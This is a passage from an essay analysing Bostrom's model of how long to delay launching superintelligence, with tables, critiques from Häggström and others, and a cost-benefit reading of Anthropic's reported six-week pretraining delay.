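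| 50% | Launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |
| Risk at launch after waiting | 69% | 19% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and safety improves fairly slowly. If safety improves fast, a short wait is enough. If it improves very slowly, people die during the wait while gaining little safety, so they do better to launch sooner despite the risk. In the worst case, they wait three decades and then accept a 69% risk of extinction.

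Replacing 1,400 years with a million in the formula barely changes the best time to launch. For a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, the delay drops only from 9.4 years to 9.1, because once the prize is very large, the timing depends mainly on the chance of living to receive it. One reader had complained that the 1,400-year figure was arbitrary and that a million years would have favoured an immediate launch in nearly every case.

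The constant death rate is a more serious weakness. It gives the right average remaining lifespan, but too many people die early. In the model, about a fifth of the people alive today would die within 9.4 years. At the actual rate of 170,000 deaths a day, about 7% would, or somewhat more as they grow older. Fewer people would therefore die during a delay of a few years than the model implies, so the best delays are probably longer than those in the table.

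### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom added three complications. People may care less about benefits that come later, life after superintelligence may be better as well as longer, and an extra year may be worth less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. The next table shows how these change the best delay when the starting risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Best delay |
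|---|---|
| None of the complications | 9.4 years |
| People discount the future at 3% a year | 11.3 years |
| Discounting, and life afterwards is twice as good | 6.7 years |
| Discounting, and life afterwards is ten times as good | 4.1 years |
| Discounting, life twice as good, and extra years lose value | 8.4 years |

Discounting alone favours waiting because it reduces the value of distant centuries more than that of the next few decades. But if life after a successful launch would be much better, discounting shortens the wait, because impatient people want that life sooner. Even if that life were infinitely good, the best delay in this example would still be 3.6 years, because a failed launch would forfeit it.

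For the last row, Bostrom used health studies suggesting that doubling the length of a life makes it only about 1.7 times as valuable. Someone with those preferences would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, as most people probably would. This caution lengthens the wait by less than two years.

People of different ages would also want different launch dates, which an average obscures. In the version without complications, a person with 10 years left should want to wait about four months, and a person with 60 years left nearly 13 years. People who are poor, ill or unhappy also have less to lose. Bostrom argued that giving extra weight to the worst off therefore favours an earlier launch. He rejected the view that people have had their fair share of life by about 70, because he thought it rests on confusing old age with the illness and loneliness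 that often come with it. That view would favour the young and a later launch.

### A pause at the end

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Until superintelligence is nearly ready, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their research. Bostrom expected a burst of progress lasting weeks or months, then about a year of fairly fast progress, and then diminishing returns.

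In many versions of this model, the best plan is to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. He summed this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he added safety tests, the best launch date depended on their results. Developers should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, even when competitors are close behind.

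A breakthrough in anti-ageing medicine would favour a longer wait, since fewer people would die in the meantime. Several readers thought Bostrom should have made this alternative central, along with cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope that later medicine can revive them. He agreed that progress in either would be a good reason to wait longer, but pointed out that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics and that longevity research has been slow.

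### The same choice under maxipok

Bostrom left the impersonal analysis for future work and told readers that he might never do it. His model can give a rough idea of the result. Someone who follows maxipok wants to maximize the probability that humanity both survives until the launch and survives the launch itself. If s is the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, and a successful launch ends all danger, that probability is

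e^(−st) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)).

It is highest when the risk from the launch has fallen to s / (s + r). This resembles the person-affecting result, but with the risk of human extinction in place of the much greater risk that any given person will die. In his survey of earlier work, Bostrom describes a 2021 model by Binder that also weighs background risk against the risk from the launch.

Suppose again that the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. If other dangers carry a risk of one in 10,000 a year, a follower of maxipok should wait 59 years, until the launch risk is just under 0.1%. If they carry a risk of one in 1,000 a year, the wait is 38 years and the launch risk 0.9%. When only living people counted, the wait was 9.4 years and the launch risk 19%. On Bostrom's assumptions, about three quarters of the people alive today would die during a 59-year wait.

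Even a 59-year wait is far shorter than the millions of years that maxipok could in principle justify, because most of the gains from safety research would have come by then and other dangers would be accumulating. If progress on safety stalled after a few years, as Bostrom's later models suggest it might, the best wait could be even shorter.

Most people care somewhat about both living people and future generations, and a little concern for future generations makes a large difference to when they would launch. One reader proposed that people might give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, a selfish person would launch after about 9 years, when the risk is 32%. Someone willing to make that sacrifice could wait about 22 years, until the risk is 16%.

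### Growth as the reward

Besides longer life, another possible reward for taking the risk is faster economic growth. Bostrom summarizes a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best length of time to run it depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

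Suppose, for example, that the AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, with a 1% yearly risk of killing everyone. A year of life is now worth six times what a person consumes in it. Consumption stays at its new level once the planner switches the AI off. If every doubling of consumption brings the same benefit, the planner should run the AI for 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If each doubling brings half the benefit of the one before, the planner should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%.

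According to Bostrom, Jones found that the planner should tolerate much more risk if the AI also reduces mortality. This makes sense because a rich person gains little from another doubling of income but may gain a lot from another century of good health. The case for taking large risks therefore depends much more on whether superintelligence would extend life than on whether it would make people rich.

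### Whether the living would take the gamble

Bostrom wrote that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. When readers objected to the person-affecting view, he replied that he would not argue that it was correct or that he endorsed it all things considered. He thought it might be one voice among several in a moral parliament, and that philosophers can learn from following a view to its conclusions. Barnett, who defends faster AI development for the sake of people alive today, gives the person-affecting view much more weight.

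Häggström was not reassured, and accused Bostrom of preparing a defence in advance so that he could publish a case for haste and then say the recommendations were not his. He also blamed Bostrom for publishing this analysis first, when superintelligence might arrive before the impersonal one. One reader complained that the paper's most memorable lines, including the comparison with surgery, omit the moral view they depend on. That criticism seems fair, although the paper's subtitle and introduction say that it covers existing people.

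A deeper objection is that existing people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. Häggström wants there to be future generations, and he expected that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of extinction for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom's model leaves out such preferences. He did consider love between the generations now alive, but thought the effects might roughly cancel out, because grandparents would delay superintelligence for their grandchildren's sake while the grandchildren would hasten it to help their grandparents.

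When a reader made a similar complaint, Bostrom replied that governments in practice care little about people who might live thousands of years from now, and not much about foreigners alive today. The reader answered that caring less about the future is very different from being indifferent to extinction, and that rules on nuclear waste are written with future centuries in mind. Neither side had evidence on how much risk people would accept. A commenter on Häggström's essay said he would take a 1% risk and seriously consider 20%.

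The model also treats death as the worst possible outcome. Several readers feared that whoever controlled superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude, or worse. If there is a 5% chance of 1,400 years in a condition ten times as bad as ordinary life is good, the highest acceptable risk of extinction falls from 97% to about 42%. A somewhat larger chance of such a future would rule out launching.

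In a footnote, Bostrom allowed that the risk of catastrophe could stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A reader pointed out that the simple model then treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. The reader argued that most people would find the second bargain monstrous, yet the first is worse for anyone who cares about the future, because it probably leaves no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom answered that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, even if the numbers match, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. His answer relies on moral considerations that the model omits, much as the side constraints that limit maxipok are not part of the rule itself.

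### Consent

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström imagined a taxi driver who asks the passengers whether to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. He objected that AI companies, unlike the driver, have asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking. Unlike the passengers, Bostrom's patient will soon die without the operation, but a surgeon would still need the patient's permission.

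Permission from the whole world is hard to define. Häggström's later essay describes the 2025 paper as insisting on informed consent, but the paper argues that this idea from medicine fits poorly. If everyone had a veto, almost no large project could go ahead, and without a veto some people would face the risk against their will. He asked instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk was a central issue that voters understood. In 2026 he suggested that developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

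This is a strong objection to a few executives making the decision, but it does not settle when to launch. A majority that votes for a 30-year delay also decides for the people who will die during it, some of whom would have taken the risk. A vote would not remove the conflict between a person with 10 years left to live and one with 60.

Häggström also discussed the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction Aaronson would accept in order to continue with AI, which he set at 2%. Häggström warned against applying such a limit to each new model separately, since 35 launches at 2% each would give humanity a 51% chance of extinction.

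### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and would wait longer if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge amount of data. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said that no incident had prompted the delay.

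In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He still argued for slowing down so that safety work could keep up.

The delay may do little to postpone superintelligence, because Anthropic's other research continues. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reported an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he thought slightly too low. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to estimate that this 14-day wait would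 delay superintelligence by 37 days.

### How much safety six weeks must buy

Suppose that a developer really did delay superintelligence by six weeks. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 7.1 million people would die in that time. If superintelligence would have saved them all, and only the 8.2 billion people alive today count, the delay must reduce the risk of extinction by

7.1 million / 8.2 billion = 0.09 percentage points.

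If 10¹⁶ future lives count instead, the necessary reduction is 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The table repeats the calculation for other delays.

| Delay of superintelligence | Deaths during the delay | Reduction needed, living people only | Reduction needed, 10¹⁶ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 340,000 | 0.004 points | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 3 days | 510,000 | 0.006 points | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 6 weeks | 7.1 million | 0.09 points | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
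| 1 year | 62 million | 0.8 points | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |

These figures are based on the assumptions that superintelligence would prevent every death, including deaths from accidents and war, and that a catastrophe would kill everyone. They give each death equal weight and leave out any danger that the delay itself creates. If superintelligence prevented only half of all deaths, the necessary reduction would be half as large. It would also be smaller if the launch were likely to fail, since a failed launch saves nobody. Using the death rate from Bostrom's model instead of the real one would raise the six-week figure to about 0.29 points.

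Whether a six-week delay can achieve this depends on the starting risk and the speed of safety research. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the delay removes about 1.2% of it. The delay is then worthwhile for people alive today if the risk starts above roughly 7%, and for someone who counts 10¹⁶ future lives if it starts above about six in 100 million. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post reported that Amodei has repeatedly put the risk at around 15–25%. With a starting risk of 20%, the delay removes 0.24 percentage points, so it is worthwhile on both views.

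The two views disagree about much longer delays. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, each extra year of waiting benefits people now alive for roughly the first ten years, or for fewer if we count the rise in their death rate as they age. A follower of maxipok should wait about 50 years if other dangers carry a risk of one in 10,000 a year. If these figures are anywhere near correct, both views favour the one- or two-year slowdown Amodei has hoped for over no slowdown.

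Anthropic's actual delay gives the company six weeks to improve the security and alignment of one model. If it postpones superintelligence by only two or three days, at most about half a million people alive today would die because of it, but researchers elsewhere would get only those few extra days before dangerous capabilities arrive.

### How a delay can raise the risk

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still thinks a full pause is "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company could lose its lead if it delayed by even six weeks.

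The commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated this with an 80% chance of a good outcome if Anthropic wins the race and 60% if a less careful competitor does. On those figures, each percentage point added to the competitor's chance of winning adds 0.2 points of risk. If six weeks of work removes 0.24 points of risk, a follower of maxipok should reject a six-week delay that raises the competitor's chance by more than 1.2 percentage points. If only people alive today count, the limit is about 0.8 points, because the delay must also make up for the deaths that occur during it. Few people could estimate such a small change in a race between companies.

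Waiting also prolongs other dangers. If these pose an existential risk of one in 10,000 a year, a six-week delay adds about 0.001 percentage points. If 10¹⁶ future lives count, that is about 16,000 times the risk reduction needed to make up for 7.1 million deaths. For a follower of maxipok, these dangers are therefore a much stronger reason to hurry than the deaths are.

Bostrom listed many other ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and leave people unwilling to pause when it would help most. Work might move to secret military projects or to countries that take fewer precautions. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, developers might make a sudden, dangerous leap once it ended. Enforcing a worldwide ban could require an oppressive system of control, and a temporary ban might lead to permanent stagnation.

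He considered it relatively safe for the leading company to use up its own lead, as Anthropic is doing on a small scale. Such a pause needs no new authority to enforce it, but it can't last long, because it ends when a competitor catches up. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, which would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible while seeking one. He would resume it only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the competition allowed.

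Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argued that the company should stop regardless of what its competitors do. He calculated that even over six generations of models, a 14-day wait for each would add up to only 84 days. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to avoid doing so. That is right if stopping makes a catastrophe less likely, but the commenter's figures show how it could do the opposite. If a company's withdrawal only gives the lead to a more reckless competitor, maxipok implies that the company should continue. Häggström's principle might still rule that out, as a side constraint against taking part in something that could kill everyone.
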